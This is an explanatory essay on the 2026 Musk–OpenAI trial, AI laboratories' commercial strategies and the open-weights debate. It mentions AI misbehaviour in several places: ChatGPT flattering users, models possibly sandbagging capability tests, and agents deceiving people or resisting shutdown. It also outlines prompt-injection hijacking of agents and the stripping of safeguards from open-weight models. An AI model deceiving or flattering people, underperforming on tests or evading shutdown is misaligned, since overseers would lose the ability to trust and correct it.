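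Sutskever's testimony helped both sides. He gave the court its most damaging account of Altman's honesty, but he also said that nobody had ever promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure," he testified. His stake in the company was worth about $7 billion, so he had a reason to defend the structure that had produced it. His account of Altman is harder to dismiss as self-interest because the stake gave him no reason to attack Altman, although he had left to start a competing laboratory. He had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI.

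His remark about the mission is the best short statement of OpenAI's case. If AGI will affect everybody, building it well may matter more than preserving the legal form of the organisation that builds it. But the people who decide whether a new structure still serves the mission may profit from that structure. Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion when he told the court that the mission had always been his first goal.

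Stuart Russell testified as an expert witness for Musk's side, which paid him $5,000 an hour. He said the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage and a growing lead over everyone else, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). He regarded this winner-take-all race as itself a threat to humanity.

If Russell is right about the advantage, every laboratory has a reason to raise as much money as it can, and Altman's claim that OpenAI needed investors becomes more convincing. But the same incentive makes the whole field more dangerous, because each company's fundraising pushes the others to raise more. It also applied to Musk, who was paying for Russell's testimony. With the jury out of the room, Judge Gonzalez Rogers observed that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described. She had told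 the lawyers that the trial was not about AI safety.

Altman said he found it hard even to make sense of the accusation that he had stolen a charity. By his account, Musk had wanted profit and control, and wanted control to pass to his children after his death. Altman told the court, "We didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person ..." He said Musk had abandoned OpenAI and put it in a very difficult position.

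Musk's lawyers concentrated on Altman's credibility. They cited Sutskever, Toner and the former chief technology officer Mira Murati. They also brought up OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman had invested, including Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. Their argument was relevant to nonprofit control, because a board cannot supervise a chief executive who misleads it, but it did not address Altman's point about the cost of AGI.

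### The verdict and what came after

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

Under the verdict form, the jurors had to stop once they found that a claim was late, so they never decided whether a charitable trust existed, whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unjustly. Musk had long known of OpenAI's plans, which weakened his case on timing. The emails in which he discussed a for-profit company in 2017 and reviewed the capped-profit announcement in 2019 make it hard to argue that the change took him by surprise, though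 they do not prove that OpenAI was entitled to make it.

Murray and Andhov think the outcome shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's obligations. A donor may come forward late or have a rival business to promote. The attorneys general had neither problem, but they had settled for negotiated conditions on the reorganisation instead of asking a court to decide what OpenAI owed the public.

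Musk promised to appeal. He called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a fig leaf, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). She thought an appeal would be difficult because the date by which he should have sued was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

Musk may also have to wait to appeal, because other parts of the lawsuit are unfinished and a party normally can't appeal until the whole case ends. The day after the verdict, he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. As of August, she had not entered one and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary based on the court's docket.

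The unresolved claims are mostly about competition. Musk and xAI argue that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals, for instance by restricting OpenAI's investors from funding competitors and by making exclusive deals for technology and computing. Gonzalez Rogers expressed doubts about these claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for fuller arguments instead of dismissing them. OpenAI has filed counterclaims for unfair competition and interference with its business, which Musk and xAI denied in August. On 1 July Gonzalez Rogers appointed retired federal judge R. David Proctor to mediate. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reports that she ordered both sides to send people with full authority to settle.

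### Plans for the stock market

The verdict removed the threat that a court would undo the company before it could sell shares to the public. OpenAI is still private. After Altman put the listing on hold in September, Brockman told a conference on 4 November that the company expected to be ready in 2027 and that most of its revenue now came from business customers (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By 1 December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027, but it has not set a date.

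In the meantime, OpenAI needs private money and has had trouble raising it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI had hoped in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than OpenAI expected, so it cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. By early December it had found $11 billion, according to NTV. That is more than Sutskever once thought all the hardware for AGI would cost, and about a quarter of the cash OpenAI will burn this year. Investors can provide far more money than donors could, but OpenAI spends so much that it can't ignore their hesitation.

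NTV, citing Bloomberg, reports that Brockman sent a memo to OpenAI's staff on 3 December. OpenAI had fallen about 20 per cent short of its internal revenue target for the last quarter, and management wanted employees to prioritise projects that would soon earn money over attracting more users. Brockman wrote that OpenAI was going to be a public company and would face closer scrutiny of its business results. He said most projects should aim to pay off within about six months, because two years was an eternity in AI. In 2017 he and Sutskever had apologised for letting the hope of a financial return two or three years away drive their decisions.

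## Should a safety-minded laboratory sell products on the way?

Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI to run their own laboratories and reached opposite conclusions about selling products. Yoshua Bengio, who never worked at OpenAI, chose the purely nonprofit form that OpenAI started with. If any of them is right, outsiders should eventually see some evidence.

| Laboratory | Legal form | Who pays | What should happen if its argument is right |
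|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a foundation | Investors and customers | Users find faults while they are still cheap to fix |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with an independent trust | Investors and customers | Rivals copy its precautions, and it slows down when a model is dangerous |
| Safe Superintelligence | Company with private investors | Investors | Researchers keep to their plan because they have no customers to please |
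| LawZero | Nonprofit | Donors | An AI without goals of its own becomes good enough to check those that have them |

### OpenAI's case for gradual deployment

OpenAI defends its products as a way to learn about safety as well as to pay for research. In February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, Altman argued that a laboratory can't predict everything people will do with a model, so its own tests will miss some faults and kinds of misuse. If it releases a series of slightly stronger models, people discover each fault while the model is too weak to do great harm, and engineers can correct it before they build the next one. Governments, schools and employers also get time to adapt, whereas they would have to adjust to the whole change at once if a laboratory hid its work until it had AGI.

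There is some evidence for this argument. When OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, it worried most about political disinformation, but in 2022 it reported that the misuse it had actually seen included spam for dubious medical products. Amodei similarly told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the first misuse of a new technology is usually petty scams (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). His company released Claude's ability to operate a computer while the model still clicked in the wrong places, because he thought it was easier to learn how to prevent abuse while the ability was limited.

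A fault in ChatGPT in April 2025 is evidence both for and against selling products. After an update, the model began flattering its users and praising plainly bad ideas. OpenAI's automated tests and a small trial had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model's manner was slightly off. Users noticed the problem within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update. But OpenAI traced the fault partly to training on users' thumbs-up ratings, so having a public product had also helped to cause it.

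Gradual deployment works best for faults that users can see. Amodei expected that sufficiently clever models might deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities, and such a model could also hide its faults from customers. Gradual deployment also works only if the steps are small, but each release pressures rivals to take a larger one, as ChatGPT did to Google when Demis Hassabis would have preferred to wait.

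In November 2026 Altman and Brockman applied the same idea to the models themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. By asking for an agreement, they all but concede that one company cannot keep the steps small by releasing its own models gradually.

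### Why Amodei left

Amodei spent about five years at OpenAI, the last two or so as vice president of research. He left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he says the group held two beliefs more strongly than most people at OpenAI. They thought that models would keep improving almost without limit as developers used more computing power, and that computing power alone would not give the models good values.

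Amodei told Fridman that the group left OpenAI because of a disagreement over how to build and commercialise models cautiously and honestly, and how to make safety more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". He rejected the common claims that it left because it disliked OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or disliked commerce. He had helped to build and commercialise GPT-3 himself. Sutskever had once given recruitment as a reason for openness, so it was not far-fetched to suspect that a laboratory might adopt a principle to attract staff.

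Trust has become more prominent in his account over time. In 2023 he said that the people who left trusted one another. In June 2026 he was blunter, asking why anyone would argue with people "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them" (Business Today, *Why argue with someone when you don't have*, 2026). Daniela Amodei told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that they were running towards something, not away from something. All of this comes from founders of a company that competes with OpenAI, but the denial about commerce fits their decision to start another business.

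### Anthropic's case for selling

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the company's reasons for building powerful models at all. Some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level, in which case researchers can't study them in smaller ones. Some safety methods also need a capable model. Constitutional AI, for example, needs one that can understand written principles, because one copy of the model checks another copy's answers against them and the company trains the model on the criticism.

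Selling products pays for Anthropic's large models, and commercial success is also supposed to give the company influence. Dario Amodei argues that if a company takes more precautions than its rivals and still prospers, customers and job-seekers will favour it and its rivals will copy it. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it doesn't matter who wins.

A sceptic can accept that safety researchers need frontier models but deny that they need to own a company that makes them. Anthropic's founders already had access to OpenAI's models before they left. Anthropic argues that the work needs an institution that can handle large models, puts safety first, and can get new safety methods into real systems quickly. This argument depends on Anthropic remaining such an institution, so its founders tried to write that into its legal structure.

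### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic did not think that being a public benefit corporation was enough to protect its mission. Its paper *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that shareholders in an ordinary benefit corporation still elect and remove the directors and have the sole right to sue them.

Anthropic's trust can appoint and remove some of the company's directors through a special class of shares that carries no right to profits. In 2023, Anthropic planned for that number to grow to a majority within four years. The trust has five trustees, chosen for their knowledge of fields such as AI safety and national security, who are meant to have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

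Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, it also gave its founders a special share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its October prospectus, explains that a company owned by the seven founders would hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Musk had wanted to own about that much of OpenAI in 2017, but at Anthropic seven people share the votes and the trust still picks most of the board.

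If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to sell, they could not forbid the sale, but they could replace their directors with people who would vote against it. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator Zvi, the founders and employees could then overrule the trust if they acted together. The employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many of their shares they have pledged to charity, which may make personal profit matter less to them. The arrangement therefore protects the mission quite well from outside investors, but much less well from Anthropic's own people if they agree with one another. At OpenAI in 2023, a staff revolt defeated the board.

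Anthropic's stock market listing strengthened one outside check, shareholders' ability to sue over its mission. Suing requires a $2 million stake, which was about 20,600 shares at the first closing price.

### Does another competitor speed up the race?

Critics had made this objection to OpenAI when it was founded to rival DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders were adding a third laboratory to the same race. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, five teams are more likely to cause a disaster than two. In the forum discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one participant feared that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two laboratories that claimed to care most about safety, were speeding up progress by racing each other. They recalled an Anthropic employee saying that the company meant to stay near the front of the race but not lead it, to avoid making it worse.

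Anthropic acknowledged the danger in 2023 and described its precautions. It generally did not publish research that would make models more capable. It had finished training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research, releasing it only when publicly available models had nearly caught up. But it mainly argued that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying obsolete systems while others built the dangerous ones.

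Anthropic held Claude back, but this did not prevent a race. A false rumour about the company still led OpenAI to rush out ChatGPT in November 2022. A lab can speed up its rivals just by being a competitor, whatever it decides to release.

Anthropic has since taken the lead. When the company filed its prospectus, Zvi judged Claude Opus 5.5 clearly the best model on offer. If the employee described the strategy correctly, Anthropic has abandoned it. A defender can say that customers pay for the best model and that a laboratory in second place would have less money and influence, but that reasoning would justify going faster in almost any circumstances.

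Safety policies provide better evidence for the race to the top. Anthropic published a set of "if-then" commitments, which require it to add specific safeguards once tests show that a model has reached a certain level of danger. If a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, for example, the company has to protect it against theft and filter its answers on that subject. Amodei told Fridman that OpenAI and Google adopted similar policies within months. But he did not think imitation was enough, and he wanted a law that bound every company. If three companies out of five are careful, he said, the other two can still cause the harm, and nobody should trust any of them to keep voluntary promises without supervision.

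### What the money has bought

Anthropic's prediction about funding came true, and it raised more than any donor could have given. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion of it in cash and short-term investments. Revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. On 19 November the company raised another $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing in history and ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion.

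It is harder to judge whether Anthropic would give up revenue for safety. The two-month delay over Claude Mythos Preview is weak evidence that it would. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing Amodei promised to pace the training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and not to give in to business or political pressure.

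The prospectus contains less of this resolve. In 2023 Anthropic planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards. Zvi reads the 2026 filing as saying that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own, but that any further slowing has to happen across the whole industry. He also finds that the business plan centres on using AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. People who fear a hard takeoff worry about this process most. In *AI #197*, Zvi credits Amodei with taking some steps alone towards the laws he wants, so the company is not simply waiting for others. But a promise to take as long as necessary means little unless the company is prepared to let rivals overtake it.

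Being overtaken would also be expensive. Anthropic owes about $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of them. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with annualised third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. A long pause in selling new models could leave it unable to pay for computers it had already ordered. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the political scientist Sarah Kreps said the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". So far Anthropic has grown so quickly that it has seldom had to choose between public benefit and revenue.

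### Safe Superintelligence: sell nothing

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after the board crisis. Jan Leike, who led a safety team with him, resigned too and accused OpenAI of breaking a promise to give the team 20 per cent of its computing power. If the accusation is right, it is an example of what Sutskever now wanted to avoid, because a popular product runs on the same computers that safety researchers need.

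In June 2024, Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. In their launch statement, quoted in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (Hetzner, 2024), they promised a single product, safe superintelligence, and "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". They said their business model would insulate their work from short-term commercial pressure. They did not say how they would repay investors or whether they had capped investors' profits.

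A laboratory that refuses to sell products still needs money and staff, and richer companies can bid for the people who work there. Meta tried to buy Sutskever's company, and Gross then left for Meta in the summer of 2025. Sutskever took over as chief executive.

Some investors seem willing to fund a laboratory before it has a product. In *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, Singh reports that SSI raised $1 billion within four months, later reached a reported valuation of $32 billion, and then received another $5 billion from the chip maker Nvidia, bringing its total to $8 billion. Singh also cites The Economist's count of 29 new research laboratories that together raised $23 billion in two years, although barely a third had released anything commercial. SSI's $8 billion is still a small fraction of what Anthropic has raised.

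By November 2025 Sutskever was less sure about selling nothing. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that SSI might release something before reaching superintelligence, because superintelligence could take so long that waiting would be impractical. His other reason was that he had come to think that people need to see powerful AI at work before they can prepare for it, and that developers learn how safe and robust a system is from its use. Marketing AI Institute quotes him as saying that "even in the straight shot scenario, you would still do a gradual release". He now imagined a system that would gain much of its ability after release by learning quickly, as a person does in a new job.

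This brings Sutskever close to Altman's argument, but they differ about timing. OpenAI releases models throughout their development and depends on the income. Sutskever would do most of the research first and then release the result in steps. His plan avoids years of commercial pressure but gives up what the laboratory could learn from users in that time. A system that keeps learning after release may also change in ways that no earlier test could show.

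Sutskever had also moved back towards his 2016 view that ideas matter more than large clusters. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said that an age of research would follow. If ideas are scarce again, a small laboratory without revenue can compete. Eight months later, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, he accepted investment from Nvidia and increased SSI's computing power about tenfold because he believed it had research worth scaling up. OpenAI had turned to investors for much the same reason, and SSI may soon need sums that only customers can provide.

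In August 2026 Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, said the company would launch its first model within days, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*. Globes also reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. By early December SSI had announced no model or product. Sutskever has therefore kept to the plan for two and a half years, which is some evidence that it works. But nobody outside the company can tell whether the research is safe or even good. Nvidia saw some of it before investing, but the public has no papers to criticise or model to test.

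### LawZero: build an AI that does not want anything

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. He thinks the main danger comes from AI agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world, because they may deceive people or resist being switched off if that helps them succeed. Companies build agents because customers will pay for software that does a whole job. Bengio wants a system that only explains and predicts, which he calls Scientist AI.

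One part of the design proposes theories that could explain its observations and estimates how likely each theory is. The other part answers questions by combining the theories' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. The system should therefore report its uncertainty instead of confidently choosing one theory.

Such a system could act as a guard. Suppose an AI agent in a hospital proposes to reorganise the patient database. Scientist AI assigns a 70 per cent probability to the theory that the change is routine, in which case the risk of destroying records is 0.1 per cent. It assigns 30 per cent to the theory that the agent has misunderstood the backup system, in which case the risk is 10 per cent. The combined risk is (0.7 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 10), or about 3.1 per cent. If the hospital tolerates no more than 1 per cent, the guard blocks the agent, even though it estimates that the change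 is probably harmless.

Bengio's plan has two obvious difficulties. First, even if the machine has no goals of its own, a person could turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some goal and then carrying out the answer. Second, a guard must understand what a very capable agent is doing, so it may need to be almost as capable itself. In that case, Anthropic's argument about the cost of frontier models would apply to LawZero too.

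LawZero started with nearly $30 million from donors. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. At that rate, LawZero's starting fund would have lasted about 14 hours. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, donated to LawZero and had also led Anthropic's first investment round, so he evidently did not think anyone had to choose between the two approaches.

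In January 2026 LawZero appointed a board that includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Its nonprofit form has kept it free of customers and shareholders, as Bengio intended, but the case for Scientist AI is still mainly theoretical. To show that Scientist AI works as a guard, LawZero would have to test it against the strongest agents, which commercial companies own.

### Outside the safety companies

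Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 without founding or joining another laboratory. He had worked at Google since 2013, when it bought the small company he had started with Sutskever and another student. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how his words affected Google, and added that Google had behaved very responsibly.

Hinton left because he believed that an employee cannot speak quite freely about his employer's business, not because of a theory about products. The worry proved reasonable in 2024, when it emerged that employees leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, as Hetzner recounts. Hinton could say what he liked, and that June he told Bloomberg that people interested in profits, such as Altman, had not wanted to spend significant resources on safety. But an independent critic cannot examine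 unreleased models, and his knowledge of the laboratories' work goes out of date. Amodei would add that arguing with other people about their vision changes little compared with building a successful rival.

Anthropic's approach has not satisfied everyone at the company either. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned in 2026 and warned that competition between developers was making it harder to put safety first. Singh reports that Coxon called for more coordination between companies and governments. Amodei describes the problem in similar terms, but Coxon no longer thought working at Anthropic was the way to solve it.

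Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta helped found reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards by trial and error. He rejects much of what the others agree on. He thinks calls for central control of AI resemble calls for central control of people, and he expects cooperation among many independent agents to work better. He helped start the Openmind Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers study the basic principles of intelligence and share their results without claiming ownership. He also works with Keen Technologies, a start-up that the programmer John Carmack founded to build AGI, so he is not opposed to business itself.

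Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods that use growing computing power beat methods built on human expertise. Amodei told Fridman that he had learned the same lesson, and he concluded that a laboratory needs very large models and therefore customers. Sutton, however, thinks today's language models lack a way to learn continually from experience, and a small group can look for one on modest computers and publish whatever it finds. If it succeeds, though, the companies with the largest computers will be able to use the discovery first.

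## Should the weights of the strongest models be released?

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their strongest models and keep the weights private. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng think the world would be better off if anyone could download models of that quality. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio think that could eventually be disastrous. The four largely agree about what happens technically when a developer posts weights, but they disagree about how much harm people could do with them and whether it is more dangerous for many people or a few companies to hold powerful models.

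### The case for keeping weights private

Hinton argues that training a large model can cost more than $100 million, which hardly any criminal gang could pay, but fine-tuning a model that somebody else has trained is cheap. R&D World quotes him as calling the release of weights "crazy" because cyber criminals can fine-tune them. In February 2024 he told a conference in Toronto that open-sourcing big models was like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American chain of electronics shops. *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024) reports that he had given up on slowing research because there was too much money behind it, and wanted regulators to keep large language models closed instead.

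Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), was more cautious. He accepted that open releases were probably doing safety more good than harm at the time, since academics could study the models and nobody could yet cause a catastrophe with them. But he objected to later releases, asking whether anyone would publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, and admitted that he found it painful to question whether sharing knowledge is always good. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, can also work on closed models, but they are much easier to find for someone who has the weights, and the developer cannot repair copies it has given away.

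For this argument to justify withholding a model, four things have to be true:

1. Nobody can recall weights after their release.
2. People who hold the weights can train away the safeguards.
3. Models will become capable of catastrophic harm.
4. If the developer keeps the weights private, dangerous people will not soon get the same ability from somebody else.

Almost nobody disputes that released weights cannot be recalled or that anyone who holds them can alter them. LeCun denies that catastrophically dangerous models are near. The assumption that the strongest models are scarce looked fairly safe in early 2024, when American companies had them, but Chinese laboratories have since weakened it.

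*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, turned these concerns into a way of deciding whether to release a particular model. They agreed that open-sourcing had done more good than harm for most software and AI. Its main benefits were outside scrutiny, faster progress and wider control over AI, and they asked whether a developer could provide each of these in a less risky way. They thought that the models of 2023 had arguably not crossed the threshold for extreme harm, but that some models in the near future would be too dangerous to release, "at least initially".

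In their framework, Seger and colleagues also wanted developers to test what other people could turn a model into, as well as how the finished model behaves. A model that behaves well in the laboratory may behave quite differently after someone else fine-tunes it.

Stuart Russell also favours strict safety rules, but his testimony at the Musk trial lends some support to the case for releasing weights. If he is right that the first company to build AGI would gain a growing lead over everyone else, keeping the strongest weights private could leave that company with enormous power.

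### The case for release

LeCun based his case mainly on power when he spoke at the United Nations in New York on 23 June 2026 (date from Richardson, 2026, *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*). He had left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which builds a different kind of AI. According to the United Nations transcript, he expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants. He argues that if a handful of companies on the American west coast and in China supply all the assistants, those companies' biases will affect what everyone learns about politics and culture. He does not think anyone can build an unbiased assistant, so he wants people to have a wide choice of assistants, just as they need more than one newspaper.

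Few countries can afford to train a leading model, but many could adapt one if they had its weights. Sergio Gago, the chief technology officer of the data company Cloudera, pointed out at the same meeting that Europeans had just become unable to use Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. He said that an institution in that position discovers it had only rented permission to use the technology. A hospital that runs downloaded weights on its own machines cannot lose access in this way.

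Ng makes an economic version of the argument. He doesn't want gatekeepers who decide how others may use AI. He also fears innovation will stagnate, as he thinks it has in mobile operating systems, which Apple and Google dominate (Cadena 3's *Expertos en IA debaten la regulación* reports his remarks in Spanish).

Bengio also worries about concentrated power but doubts that releasing weights would prevent it. He argues that the growing cost of training the most advanced systems will leave few organisations able to train them, and that those few will be immensely powerful whether or not they release the weights. He would require them to include outsiders in their governance and disclose what their systems can do.

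LeCun's favourite precedent is the web's move to open-source software. In the late 1990s anyone starting a website had to buy proprietary machines and software from companies such as Sun Microsystems, but within a few years cheap hardware running open-source software had replaced them. This precedent is less comforting than it seems because programmers could write that software in their spare time, whereas somebody has to pay for an enormous training run before there are any weights to share. If the company that pays stops publishing, as Meta largely has, its users can keep the old model but will not get a new one.

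LeCun's answer is Project Tapestry, in which many countries and institutions would train one open model together without sharing their data. Suppose Kazakhstan and Vietnam start with copies of the same model, in which one of the weights is 0.50. Each trains its copy on its own books and newspapers, which moves that weight to 0.56 in Kazakhstan and 0.48 in Vietnam. They exchange the new weights but not the texts. In the simplest scheme, they average the two values to 0.52 and continue training from there, so both countries influence the shared model.

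If it worked, Tapestry would make open models depend much less on one company's willingness to release them. LeCun had tried and failed to persuade Meta's leaders to take a large part in a similar project. Tapestry held its first workshop in Paris in May 2026, with participants from countries including India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, so it was still recruiting when he spoke. He admitted that getting everyone to work together was a problem.

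### How LeCun answers the fear of misuse

Preventing concentrated power would not justify releasing weights that could kill millions of people, so LeCun's case also depends on the dangers being small. He told the United Nations that language models almost never give people information they could not find in a textbook or a library. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) quotes LeCun comparing the restriction of AI for security reasons to restricting the printing press in the fifteenth century, and calling it "medieval obscurantism". According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he drew the same comparison at the VivaTech conference in Paris and said that language models spread knowledge instead of generating it.

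The comparison works well for a model that only answers questions, but less well for an agent, which can carry out what a book only describes. LeCun also makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he accepts that models can invent new things a little, because a computer can check the results automatically. Hacking, the misuse for which there is most evidence, falls within this exception, because it is largely a coding problem and the attacker finds out at once whether an attempt worked.

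He replies that a system that finds weaknesses can help its owner repair them. He is certain that the defenders outnumber the attackers and are cleverer, and he regards an AI bringing down an electricity grid as a James Bond plot.

LeCun calls language models "intrinsically unsafe" because somebody can always find a prompt their designers did not foresee, but he thinks this matters little while the models are not very clever. For more intelligent systems that may come later, he is working on a design he calls objective-driven AI. Such a system would predict the results of its possible actions and search for a plan that achieves its objective within safety limits set by its designers. LeCun says users could not get round these limits with a clever prompt, as long as the system's predictions were accurate.

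That would help against misuse of a hosted system. But anyone with the weights and code could delete a safety limit before running the system, without needing a prompt. So Hinton's objection to giving such systems away still applies even if the design succeeds.

### Do safeguards survive release?

People have stripped the safeguards from some open-weight models within days of their release. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by the European think tank CFG, counts thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" versions of advanced models on the hosting site Hugging Face. Users call a model "abliterated" when someone has deliberately removed its tendency to refuse. Making one takes little money or skill, and anyone can download one for free.

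CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, got more encouraging results when it tried to hijack agents built on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In these attacks, an outsider hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. No publicly available attack succeeded. GLM-5.2 also seemed to withstand attacks by specialists for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the closed American models in the test.

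This protects an honest user from a dishonest stranger, but it doesn't stop a dishonest owner, who already controls the model and has no need to hijack it. The same is true of separate safety filters, which a school can install but a criminal will leave out. One example is Shieldstral, a small open-weight program from the French company Mistral that screens text and images.

### Evidence from hacking

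CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models.

Criminals use open weights, as Hinton predicted, but they also get into closed models. That gives some support to a July 2026 open letter, signed by 235 companies, which argues that closed models are not inherently safe because they can be breached or misused (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Still, a company that discovers resold access can close the account, while nobody can cut off access to a model that has been downloaded.

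The agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. This fits LeCun's view that defence is possible. But many small organisations do not follow good practice now, so they may not defend themselves.

The defenders' best example is Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also reports a reply from Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, who called this overstated. He said a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face has excellent engineers and is used to running models, so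 its success is little evidence of how a hospital would manage.

Hinton worries about attacks that need less and less human effort. At a conference in August, he described University of Toronto research on a computer worm that uses language models and costs very little to make. An ordinary worm looks for the same security flaw in every machine, so a single patch stops it, but this one searches each machine for a new flaw. If such worms became common, the defenders LeCun has in mind would have to find and repair many flaws instead of one.

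### Evidence from biology

LeCun argues that a recipe for a biological weapon is relatively easy to find, but that making the weapon is incredibly complicated, particularly for someone who wants to survive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested something close to the difficult part in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

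This is good evidence for LeCun's view of those models, and much better than intuition. It does not settle the question for later ones. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and a better model might provide the troubleshooting a beginner needs when an experiment fails.

A trial of this size could also miss a real effect. If 5 of 75 people succeeded without AI and 10 of 75 succeeded with it, the success rate would have doubled, but with so few successes the difference could easily be due to chance and would not be statistically significant. The trial also studied novices. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who thought people of middling ability posed the greatest danger, would worry more about someone who has laboratory training and lacks only a few pieces of knowledge.

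Bengio adds a danger that trials with human volunteers cannot measure. He argues that people have seldom used biological weapons in war mainly because a pathogen can spread back to the attacker and mutate so that no cure works. An AI that aimed to eliminate humanity would not be deterred by those risks. He also disputes the hope that many good AIs would defeat a few bad ones, since a pathogen can spread around the world while the defenders are still looking for a treatment. His argument assumes an AI that pursues such a goal by itself, and LeCun thinks human-level systems may be decades away.

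### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. R1 did about as well on mathematics and coding tests as o1, which OpenAI had first previewed four months earlier.

Eighteen months later another Chinese laboratory, Moonshot AI, launched Kimi K3. Within a day it replaced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched ranking for one kind of coding, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). No Chinese model had led that ranking before. Moonshot said it would publish the weights by 27 July.

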